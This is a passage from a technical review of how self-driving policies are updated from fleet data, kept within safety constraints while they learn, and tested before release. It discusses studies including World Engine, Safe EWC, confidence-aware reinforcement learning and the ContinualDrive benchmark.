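*World Engine* (2026) describes a process that researchers tested with Huawei, whose driving system is in more than a million vehicles. The process starts from ordinary recordings instead of takeovers. Software runs the current policy on each recorded scene in a simple simulator and flags the scenes where the policy collides or leaves the road. The software then rebuilds these scenes with realistic camera images, and a learned traffic model generates many variations, such as a nearby driver cutting in more aggressively. The policy trains on these scenes by reinforcement learning, with real recordings mixed in and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

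The study compared several kinds of training data on nuPlan. A rare scene counted as a success if the car avoided a collision and stayed on the road for four seconds.

| Added training | Success in rare scenes | Progress in rare scenes | Open-loop score in common scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
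| Generated scenes, replayed | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Full method | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

Reinforcement learning on recordings of the rare scenes improved the open-loop score in those scenes from 47.1 to 59.2 but did not raise the success rate. Replaying generated scenes raised the success rate, but the car made much less progress and did worse in common scenes. The full method, in which the policy drove through the generated scenes and other vehicles reacted to it, avoided both problems.

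In Huawei's own simulator, the update reduced collisions by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenarios. In 10,986 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%. On roads in Shanghai, the updated version drove about 200 km without an intervention, while the earlier version needed one. This road test provides almost no evidence of an improvement, because a system that needed one intervention per 200 km on average would still complete 37% of such tests without any.

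A driverless car has no driver whose takeovers could reveal bad driving, so its operator needs another way to find it. Waymo (2026) runs the Critic, its software for flagging poor driving, in simulation as well as on the road, so the company can find some rare failures before they happen in traffic. Developing the Critic together with the driving software and simulator makes it easier to turn a flagged event into training data. But related models may also miss the same problems, and a failure that the Critic misses may never enter training.

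Companies release updates repeatedly, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most research still uses feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round of training. *World Engine* also reports results for only one round, because further rounds tended to destabilise its small research model. R2LPL improved over five cycles, but without replay its score fell in the fifth. Forgetting may explain both the instability and the drop, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

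### Learning from unlabelled video

Fleets also record a lot of driving in which nothing goes wrong. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, ∞-Driver, that learned from ten million frames of YouTube driving videos. The videos contain no record of steering or speed, so five networks estimated the filming car's movement from consecutive images, and the driving policy learned to imitate the average of their estimated paths. Where the five disagreed strongly, the software smoothed the estimate using neighbouring frames. It filtered out the worst examples and kept the most uncertain of the rest for replay.

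In a test on ten cities in sequence, with 3,000 stored images, ∞-Driver's planned paths were off by 0.66 m on average, compared with 0.76 m for the best competing method. Its error on earlier cities rose by 0.07 m, half as much as the competitor's. After training on the YouTube videos, the errors were 1.13 m for ∞-Driver and 1.18 m for the best competing method.

These were open-loop tests, so they do not measure how well the policy recovers from its own mistakes. Ordinary video helps the policy learn about new streets and weather, but the policy copies whatever the filmed drivers did and gets no information about its own failures.

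### Failures that never reach the log

A company's log of failures is a biased sample. If situation *i* occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ, the policy fails in it with probability *f*ᵢ, and the company records such a failure with probability *r*ᵢ, its share of the log is

*p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*f*ⱼ*r*ⱼ.

Logs of driver takeovers underrepresent failures that drivers seldom notice. Suppose a fleet hesitates too long at 1,000 junctions in a month and passes 100 cyclists too closely. Drivers take over in 60% of the hesitations, because a queue is forming behind them, but in only 10% of the close passes, because they seldom notice them. The log contains 600 hesitations and 10 close passes, so close passes make up less than 2% of the log, although they are 9% of the failures. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, navigation was the largest category, at 36%, perhaps partly because drivers notice missed turns.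 Drivers who switch the system off before a junction they distrust also leave no record of a failure there.

Filtering adds its own bias. Yang and colleagues kept only the disengagements that their simulator could reproduce, which removed unnecessary takeovers but probably also real failures caused by something the simulator lacks. *World Engine* cannot find a type of danger that no car has recorded. Engineers can add some dangers artificially. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) inserted threatening road users into 53 reconstructed scenes and obtained a feasible threat in 979 of 1,060 attempts. Training two planners on manoeuvres that evade these threats improved their paths in critical scenes, but the benefit in closed-loop driving differed between them.

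Training on failures can also make a policy too cautious. In ordinary traffic, a parked van seldom hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. If most vans in the training data hide one, the policy may learn to stop for every van. *OnCue* (2026) measured this effect with generated scenes in which an obstruction hides another road user. Two planners were trained on an equal mix of ordinary recordings and safe responses to such hazards. When no hazard was present, one drove 41.3 m in eight seconds and the other 38.1 m, compared with 52.9 m and 52.2 m after training on recordings alone. Gao and colleagues drew only 20% of their training examples from takeovers and the rest from the original data, mainly to prevent forgetting.

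### When a correction spreads

A correction for one junction can make the policy worse at others. Suppose a fleet passes through a difficult junction 200 times a week and fails 5% of the time. An update that lowers this rate to 1% reduces failures there from 10 a week to 2. If the same update raises the failure rate at all other junctions from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the fleet passes through them 100,000 times a week, failures there rise from 10 to 20. Total weekly failures rise from 20 to 22, although a test at the difficult junction would show an 80% improvement.

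Limiting the changes reduces this risk. Ren and colleagues replaced training targets only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the new path scored clearly higher. Without these limits, the software replaced 78% of the targets instead of 34%, and the success rate fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Another option is confidence-aware reinforcement learning, which uses the new behaviour only where there is enough evidence that it beats the old.

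Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and write a rule for the junction, such as a lower speed limit in the map. This cannot cause forgetting, but *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that hand-written fixes take a lot of engineering work and may conflict with other driving functions. For example, a rule that makes the car wait longer for cyclists could leave it standing in the path of a tram.

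## Keeping to safety limits while the system learns

An update that teaches a car to hesitate less at junctions may also teach it to accept smaller gaps in traffic. If a single reward covers both progress and safety, enough extra progress can outweigh a small increase in danger. Engineers can instead train with a separate safety constraint, a limit on harm or risk that the policy must stay within even when exceeding it would earn more reward.

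### Constrained decision processes

A constrained decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost as well as a reward. The cost *c* is zero for a safe step and positive for an unsafe one, such as driving too close to the car ahead. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost, discounted in the same way, stays within a limit *d*:

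E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ *d*.

This is a limit on an average, so individual drives can exceed it. Suppose the cost is the undiscounted number of seconds a car spends too close to the one ahead, and the limit is one second per drive. A policy that tailgates for 100 seconds in one drive out of 100, and never in the others, meets the limit exactly. Discounting also gives later violations less weight. At ten steps a second and with γ at 0.99, a collision after 30 seconds counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

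Researchers call a limit on the average a soft constraint and a limit that must hold at every step a hard constraint. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns a soft constraint into a hard one by tracking how much of the safety budget is left. If a policy has a budget of 10 and has used 4 with 100 steps to go, each remaining step may use at most 0.06. The method, LILAC+, lowers this allowance when it predicts dense traffic, aggressive drivers or poor sensing, or when conditions may change faster than the policy can adapt. In simulated motorway merging, it produced fewer violations than fixed constraints, with competitive reward. However, it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car cannot do.

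### Dry roads, icy roads and three requirements

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the constrained process to changing conditions. Suppose a policy has learned to drive on dry roads and now trains on icy ones. Let *V* be a policy's expected total reward and *C* its expected total cost on each surface. The new policy π should

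maximise *V*_ice(π)

while keeping *V*_dry(π) ≥ *V*_dry(π_old) − ε,

*C*_dry(π) ≤ *d*_dry and *C*_ice(π) ≤ *d*_ice.

Here π_old is the policy at the end of its dry-road training, and ε is the loss of performance the engineers will tolerate. If the old policy earned 100 on dry roads and ε is 5, the new one must still earn at least 95 there. This prevents the car from learning to crawl on ice and then crawling on dry roads too. The cost limits require the car to keep a safe distance on both surfaces.

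A policy can become less safe during training without getting worse at making progress. If training on ice changes the weights so that the car follows others at 10 m on dry roads instead of 25 m, its dry-road reward may stay the same or rise, and a test that measured only reward would not detect the forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, may not prevent this. If the sample of earlier driving contains few close calls, EWC assigns little importance to weights that matter only in those situations.

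The requirements may also be impossible to meet together. For example, a policy that cannot detect ice may stay within both safety limits only by driving too slowly on dry roads.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested existing methods on three simulated robots. The two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. After every million training steps, they lose legs or get them back, and each condition returns later. The third robot is an arm that turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

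The comparison covered eight methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ignores the cost. PPO-Lag subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the cost is above its limit. CPPO-PID adjusts the multiple with a feedback controller. CPO chooses each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. PPO with EWC and PPO with replay address forgetting but ignore the cost.

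Coursey and colleagues added two methods. Safe EWC combines PPO and EWC but trains on the reward *r* − 5*c*, so unsafe steps receive less reward. Cost-Fisher EWC keeps the original reward but changes how EWC measures importance, weighting each sample of earlier behaviour by 1/(1 + *c*). A sample with no cost counts fully, while one in which the mug is lying on its side has a cost of 90 and counts 1/91 as much. This protects the network weights behind safe behaviour and lets training overwrite those behind unsafe behaviour.

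In the table, forgetting is the loss of reward or success when a condition returns, relative to the improvement from training.

| Method | Runner's reward | Runner's forgetting | Runner's cost | Arm's success | Arm's forgetting | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
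| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

On HalfCheetah, CPO cut the safety cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Replay had a low cost mainly because the robot only learned to run slowly. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot little, but earned about a fifth less reward than PPO. Its advantage over CPO in cost is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs and conditions was 452. The advantage was clearer on Ant, where Safe EWC had a cost of 312 and CPO had a cost of 886.

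Safe EWC did much worse with the arm, which completed its task only 14% of the time. An arm that rarely reaches its target also rarely touches the mug and has little skill to forget, so its low cost and low forgetting are not evidence that it learned to do the task safely. The penalty is 450 points for every step the mug is on its side, which may have taught the arm to stay away.

Cost-Fisher EWC kept the reward high and slightly reduced forgetting on HalfCheetah, but its safety cost was 16 times that of Safe EWC. On Ant, it had the highest reward and the highest safety cost of all the methods. It allows training to overwrite unsafe behaviour but does nothing to make the new behaviour safer.

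Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The HalfCheetah results were identical, to the last digit, to those of EWC without any cost penalty. The researchers suggest that the term was too weak, but identical results imply that it had no effect. This is probably because a recorded cost does not depend on the weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient.

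CPO's violations also rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the button task returned. Similarly, a car that leaves enough room for cyclists might stop doing so while it trains for a new city, even if the rule about cyclists has not changed.

None of these tests involved driving. The learner received a signal when conditions changed, while a car would have to detect a change itself, and the constraints limited only the average cost. Losing a leg is also a more drastic change than most that a car would face. An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), found that when only something like mass or friction changed, one policy could handle every condition, so continual learning was unnecessary. But the robots in that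 study did not have to brake for obstacles, so a car may still need to adapt to ice.

### Action filters and barrier functions

A policy trained with a cost limit can still choose an unsafe action, so engineers add protections outside the learner that policy updates don't change. One such protection is an action filter, which checks each action before the car carries it out. If *A*(*s*) is the set of actions that satisfy the hard constraints in state *s*, the filter allows any action in *A*(*s*) and replaces any other with one from the set, such as the one closest to the policy's choice.

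The filter works only if at least one safe action is left. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary queue 20 m away on packed snow has none, because it needs 49 m to stop. A barrier function can determine how much earlier the filter has to act.

A barrier function *h*(*s*) measures how much safety margin remains. For a queue at distance *D*, it can be that distance minus the braking distance:

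*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*μg*).

The filter then allows only actions that leave at least a fixed share of the margin after each step:

*h*(*s′*) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(*s*), with α between 0 and 1.

If the margin starts positive and every step satisfies this rule, the margin cannot become negative. Suppose α is 0.1 and the filter checks ten times a second. At a steady 50 km/h, the car loses 1.4 m of margin per step. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the rule allows this until the margin falls to 14 m, which happens 26 m from the queue. The car must then start slowing down, well before the 12 m point, where only an emergency stop could prevent a collision.

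This calculation is only as good as the friction value. If the road is covered in packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, but the filter still assumes 0.8, it calculates a margin of 14 m when the car can no longer stop. Even if the car braked as hard as the snow allowed from that point, it would hit the queue at 34 km/h. A simpler filter that waited until the last moment and then braked fully would cause an impact at

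*v* √(1 − *μ*_true/*μ*_assumed),

which is 43 km/h here. The car would lose only 13% of its speed before the crash.

Coursey and colleagues count barrier functions among the methods that depend on an accurate model. Updating the friction estimate helps only if the car can measure the change in time, which is difficult while it is driving gently. More generally, Tomashevskiy (2026) writes in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* that constraints written for the original conditions can become inefficient or unsafe after a change.

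### Confidence-aware reinforcement learning

Engineers can also keep a trusted policy in the car and let the learned policy drive only where there is enough evidence that it is better. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) pairs a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

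They estimated confidence from the training data with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, a version of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of *n* independent results varies around the true mean with a standard error of about σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. In an invented example, the trusted policy gets through a junction in 70% of attempts, and the learned policy has succeeded in 16 out of 20, or 80%. The standard deviation of a single attempt is 0.4, so the standard error is 0.09. With 95% confidence, the learned policy's true success rate is at least about 65%, which is too low to justify a switch because it is below the trusted policy's 70%. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, this lower bound rises to 73%, and the learned policy can take over.

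Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, developed this into DCARL, a method for cars that learn from data collected while driving. It is designed so that more training never worsens performance, and it does not need long pre-training. In simulations and on an experimental vehicle, it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage of learning.

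The team also demonstrated DCARL on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Cao told CGTN (2023) that the cars could learn in new situations and performed better as they drove farther and collected more data. These trials are evidence that the method can run on a real car. Guaranteeing that training never makes driving worse would require much more evidence, because an update can do harm in situations that a short trial doesn't include.

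In a companion study, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give an explicit rule for choosing between the policies. Ten networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, estimate the total reward *Q* that would follow from each policy's action. The car uses the learned action only if all of these conditions hold:

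- the average estimate is at least as high for the learned action as for the trusted one;
- the share of networks that prefer the learned action exceeds a threshold, *p*;
- both actions have appeared in training at least *n* times in similar situations.

Otherwise it uses the trusted action. Suppose eight of the ten networks rate the learned action higher, with average estimates of 0.82 for that action and 0.75 for the trusted one, but the learned action has appeared only 12 times and *n* is 30. The trusted policy keeps control. Raising *p* makes the car rely more on the trusted policy and less on what it has learned.

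Zhou and colleagues tested the rule in CARLA on an unprotected left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights. An attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for too long. Over 300,000 frames of training data, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. An ordinary learned policy was worse than the trusted policy until about 120,000 training steps, while the combined system was better than the trusted policy throughout. At the end, about 52 of every 1,000 attempts still failed. The rule sets no limit on harm because it only requires the system to do at least as well as the trusted policy.

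The minimum number of training examples matters because disagreement between the networks is a weak sign of unfamiliarity. The variance of their estimates was 0.005 in a situation that had appeared 431 times in training, 0.013 in one that had appeared 38 times, and only slightly higher, 0.017, in one that had never appeared.

Counting how often a situation has appeared does not help if the description of the situation leaves out what has changed. In the left-turn experiment, the state contained the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings but not the friction of the road, so a familiar junction would still count as familiar after it became icy. The networks' estimates would still be based on dry-road experience, and the rule could leave the learned policy in control.

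The trusted policy may also be out of date. In the experiment, this policy was a planner that predicted other vehicles' motion with a preset model, such as one that assumes they continue in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose a left turn takes 5 seconds and an oncoming car is 80 m away at 50 km/h. At constant speed the car would arrive after 5.8 seconds, so the planner turns. But if the oncoming driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the car covers 82 m in 5 seconds and reaches the junction before the turn is complete. If drivers in a new city often accelerate to close a gap, switching to this planner would provide little protection.

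### Adjusting caution to the situation

Later work varies the level of caution instead of fixing it. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) trains candidate policies with different levels of caution and selects among them based on the system's confidence that it can get through the current situation. This avoids driving cautiously everywhere to be safe in rare cases.

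Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present SAGE, which hands control to a human expert or a fallback policy when a risk score is too high. The score is

*F* = β*ĉ* + (1 − β)*σ̂*,

where *ĉ* is the predicted probability of a safety violation, *σ̂* is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets their relative importance. The threshold for handing over falls when the system's recent predictions have been poor. With β at 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a score of 0.4. The learned policy would keep control if the threshold were 0.6 in familiar traffic, but not if it had fallen to 0.35 in unfamiliar traffic. SAGE then trains the policy on the expert's driving.

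Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in tests that included simulated scenes with hidden pedestrians and real trials with a ground robot. But SAGE calculates *σ̂* by averaging several models' uncertainty about their own predictions. If one model confidently predicts that a van will yield and another that it won't, *σ̂* stays low even though the predictions conflict. Lowering the threshold partly makes up for this, but that happens only after the system has made poor predictions.

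### Safe adaptation after transfer to a real robot

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested safe continual learning on a real industrial robot arm. They first trained a policy in a simulator with randomised joint behaviour and sensor noise, then continued training it on the real arm. EWC kept the weights close to those learned in simulation.

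If the cost is clearly above its limit, the training step only reduces the cost, and if it is clearly below, the step only increases the reward. Near the limit, the method combines the cost and reward gradients and removes the parts that conflict. During training on the real arm, the limit was a tenth of the one used in simulation.

Josifovski and colleagues compared four ways of adapting a robot arm's policy. In one task, the arm had to reach four targets one after another without rotating its joints too far.

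| Method of adaptation | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward only | The arm sped up, overshot and hit its joint limits |
| Reward with EWC | The same problem |
| Reward and safety | Better on the current target, worse on the others |
| Reward and safety with EWC | Better overall across all four targets |

Where the simulated policy performed poorly, the version with EWC took longer to become safe, because EWC protects old weights even when they cause mistakes.

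In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without colliding with its stand. On the real arm, the policy from the simulator succeeded 20% of the time and the adapted one 60%, without any safety violations in the final test. These rates come from five training runs, so they may represent only one and three successes out of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The arm practised this grasp about 100 times with the box in a single position, and it could stop safely after a collision. A car cannot practise this way in traffic. The method also assumes that real conditions lie within the range covered in simulation, and it cannot detect when they fall outside that range. If a car's simulated training included no ice, the car could therefore keep adapting on an icy road using a policy and a danger estimate that were both learned on roads with more grip.

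## Testing an update before release

Before releasing an update, a company needs to know whether the new version drives better than the deployed version in simulation, and whether the simulator predicts what will happen on the road. For example, an update could score higher only because it relies on simulated drivers who always yield.

### ContinualDrive's 24 series of updates

ContinualDrive, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on the first question. They tested two planners that learned from recordings of human driving. PlanTF predicts a path directly, while Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path. Li and colleagues trained the "deployed" PlanTF themselves and used the published weights for Diffusion Planner.

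One study divided 413,939 samples of nuPlan driving into seven groups, with names such as "waiting for pedestrian to cross" and "stationary in traffic", and trained each planner on one group after another. Each run therefore consists of seven successive updates. The study compared four methods: full fine-tuning, small adapters (0.6% to 1.6% of the parameters), adapters with replay of 512 stored samples from each completed group, and adapters with gradient projection.

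Every combination of planner and method ran three times: in the main order, in the same order with a different random seed, and in reverse order. After the last update, the planner drove 56 simulated 20-second scenarios, eight from each group, in which other road users replayed their recorded movements. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes a minimum amount of progress.

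| Version | Main run | Second seed | Reverse order | Newly failed, main run | Newly passed, main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.528 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 | 12 | 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 | 9 | 5 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 | 9 | 3 |
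| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 1 | 3 |

PlanTF got worse in every run. Diffusion Planner lost more than half its score with plain adapters in the main run but kept its score with replay. Li and colleagues compared each of the 24 final versions with the deployed version on score and pass rate, in two kinds of simulated traffic. None of the 96 confidence intervals for the differences lay above zero, so no method measurably improved on the deployed version.

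The test could still have missed a small improvement. For Diffusion Planner with replay, the measured gain was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to +0.062. With 56 scenarios, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. To detect a gain of 0.05 as reliably, it would have needed about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner.

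Li and colleagues therefore tested the eight final versions from the main order on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed version. Diffusion Planner reached 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 before the updates. These figures have no confidence intervals. In another 18 runs, which used LoRA adapters, four finished with higher scores than the deployed version in replayed traffic, but the gains were at most 0.022, too little to confirm with the small set of scenarios.

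Forgetting accounts for much of the damage. When Li and colleagues trained on all seven groups together, PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. But joint training did not beat the deployed version either, so preventing forgetting would have avoided most of the loss without producing a gain.

### An open-loop release test

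Suppose a company approved every update that brought the planned path closer to the human driver's. On the 5,120 recorded samples used for open-loop testing, this rule would have approved 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, and all six scored lower than the deployed version in closed loop. With replay, for example, PlanTF's mean path error in the main run fell from 3.56 m to 3.03 m, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454.

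Six runs passed a second open-loop test, which used the planner's first eight-second path in each closed-loop scenario. Seven different runs passed at least one of the two tests, and the closed-loop loss was statistically clear in three of them. Two runs passed even a stricter version of the second test, which required a statistically clear reduction in path error. Both scored 0.074 lower than the deployed version in closed-loop testing, a loss too small to confirm with the 56 scenarios.

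A useful update can also fail an open-loop test. In the main run, after PlanTF with adapters finished training on its last group, its path error on the other groups rose by 1.56 m. But its closed-loop score on those groups rose by 0.226, and it passed 13 more scenarios without failing any it had passed before.

Open-loop results were still informative. They ranked the PlanTF runs in roughly the same order as the closed-loop scores, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and they showed the worst failure, a rise in Diffusion Planner's path error from 2.98 m to 11.17 m with plain adapters. Li and colleagues recommend open-loop tests for detecting such collapses and closed-loop tests for deciding on a release.

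### What backward transfer leaves out

Backward transfer compares the planner's final score on each earlier group with its score just after learning that group, so it does not compare the updated planner with the deployed version.

Let *Q*(*i*, *j*) be the score after update *i* on the group learned in update *j*, and *Q*(0, *j*) the deployed version's score on that group. The total change on a group has two parts:

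*Q*(7, *j*) − *Q*(0, *j*) = [*Q*(*j*, *j*) − *Q*(0, *j*)] + [*Q*(7, *j*) − *Q*(*j*, *j*)].

The first bracket is the change by the time the planner has just learned the group, and the second is the change after that. For the last group the second bracket is zero, because no update follows. Backward transfer is the average of the second bracket over the other six groups. Averaging the whole equation over all seven groups therefore gives

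total change = change when just learned + (6/7) × backward transfer.

Suppose a deployed planner scores 0.80 at roundabouts, then 0.60 after training on them, and still 0.60 after the last update. Its backward transfer at roundabouts is zero, although it has lost a quarter of its original score.

PlanTF followed this pattern. Averaged over its 12 runs, its closed-loop score was already 0.130 below the deployed version's when each group had just been learned. Backward transfer was only −0.007, with an interval from −0.096 to +0.086, and the total change was −0.135. A company that looked only at backward transfer would have detected no forgetting and missed that the planner had become clearly worse.

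After training on a group, a planner can still drive worse on it than the deployed version does. One reason is that earlier updates had already lowered its score there. In all 24 runs, training lowered the average closed-loop score on groups that the planner had not reached yet, and learning a group usually did not restore the deployed version's score. Another reason is that training rewarded similarity to human paths rather than good driving. In every PlanTF run, learning a group brought the planned paths closer to the human ones on average, but this did not make the final version drive better than the deployed one.

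In the main order, 44% to 93% of the loss measured just after learning came from the first update, depending on the method. The deployed PlanTF had already trained on the group used in that update, so the loss suggests that the way training resumed did harm, regardless of what the new data contained.

### Scenarios an update newly fails

An average pass rate can also stay level while individual results change. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues compared 576 results from just after learning with the final results in the same scenarios. Two in five had changed, but the pass rate hardly moved because the planner newly failed 116 scenarios and newly passed 117.

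The final PlanTF versions failed 146 scenarios that the deployed version had passed, and passed 56 that it had failed. For Diffusion Planner, the figures were 107 and 23. These are totals over 12 runs, so the same scenario can count several times.

McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the scenarios whose result stayed the same and assumes that each of the others was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With full fine-tuning in the main run, PlanTF newly failed 19 scenarios and newly passed 4. An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. With replay, it newly failed 9 and newly passed 5, and an imbalance at least that large would arise about 42% of the time. The best result in the study was two gains and no losses, but an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance 50% of the time when only two results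 change.

Some changes in test results come from the randomness of training. Pairs of runs with the same method and order but different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. If a company retrains with several seeds and the update fails at the same pedestrian crossing every time, the new data or method is a more likely cause than chance.

### One damaging group

Diffusion Planner with plain adapters collapsed mostly because of training on one group, "stationary in traffic". In the main run this group came last, and training on it raised the mean path error on the other six groups by 8.22 m. In reverse order it came first and did similar damage, but later updates repaired most of it, so the final score was 0.776, compared with 0.318 in the main run. In a third order it came fourth, and the next update again undid the damage.

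The order therefore determined whether the damage remained at the end. Replay ended 0.510 points ahead of plain adapters in the main run, but only 0.011 ahead in reverse order. A company may release any version in such a series, so a good final score is not enough if an earlier release had performed very badly. PlanTF with adapters, for instance, ended the main run at 0.378 after falling to 0.198 one update earlier.

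Replay removed almost 99% of the damage when the stationary group came last, but none when it came first, because the buffer was still empty. A company could fill the buffer with the deployed version's training data before the first update, but no method in the study did so.

The size of the group does not fully explain the damage. When Li and colleagues limited every group to 10,000 samples, training on the stationary group still raised the error on the others by 3.94 m. The training procedure may have contributed. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average over many training steps, which smooths out fluctuations, but Li and colleagues trained and tested the unaveraged weights in their updates. They did not test averaging during the updates.

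An eighth group, high-speed driving, was held out of all the updates. In the main run, Diffusion Planner with replay forgot little about the groups it had trained on, but its path error at high speed rose from 4.70 m to 7.92 m. Replaying the new groups could not protect high-speed driving because none of them required it.

### How far the result applies

ContinualDrive imitates a stream of new data by regrouping old recordings. It uses no data from a deployed fleet, and the groups do not follow the order in which the recordings were made. The group names are also unreliable, because in five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples have the scenario type in the name. The group called "pick-up and drop-off" contains only car parks in training, while 620 of its 640 test samples show pick-up and drop-off areas. The planners received the positions of other road users, so the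 benchmark does not test perception.

The 56 scenarios are few and not fully independent, since some come from the same drive. All runs in the main comparison used the same training recipe, with 20 passes through each group and without selecting the best intermediate version. A company would normally try several recipes and discard a version that had collapsed. The results are therefore evidence that further training on expert recordings can easily make a planner worse, but they do not show that it always will.

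R2LPL, which searches for corrections to a planner's own mistakes, had much better results. Gong and colleagues reported that five rounds raised the nuPlan score by 15.87 points on a broad set of 1,118 scenarios, 21.51 points on a random set and 22.84 points on the hard set. These gains would be 0.16 to 0.23 on ContinualDrive's scale, although the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

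Nobody has run both methods under the same conditions, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The training data probably matter most. Li and colleagues trained on what human drivers did, while R2LPL trained on better actions for situations its own planner got into. Fine-tuning R2LPL's planner on human driving alone hardly changed its score. A low starting score is a weaker explanation, because PlanTF also started low and still got worse.

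The tests also favoured R2LPL because it collected its corrections in the same scenarios it was scored on. Li and colleagues kept training and test drives separate.

The same nuPlan results raise doubts about the scores. Gong and colleagues report that human drivers' recorded paths score 85.96 on the hard set when other road users replay their recorded movements, but 68.80 when the other vehicles follow a formula. The same paths score worse in the second test because a recorded driver cannot react to vehicles that now move differently. The updated planner scored 78.38 in that test, almost ten points above the recorded humans, but this is not evidence that it would drive better than them on a road.

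### Paired tests

Engineers can check whether a simulator predicts how software will perform on the road by recreating a real drive in simulation, running the same software in it, and comparing the two results. The studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues compare different things, including perception performance, the path driven and the similarity of the sensor data. In some of these studies, the drive treated as real is also partly simulated.

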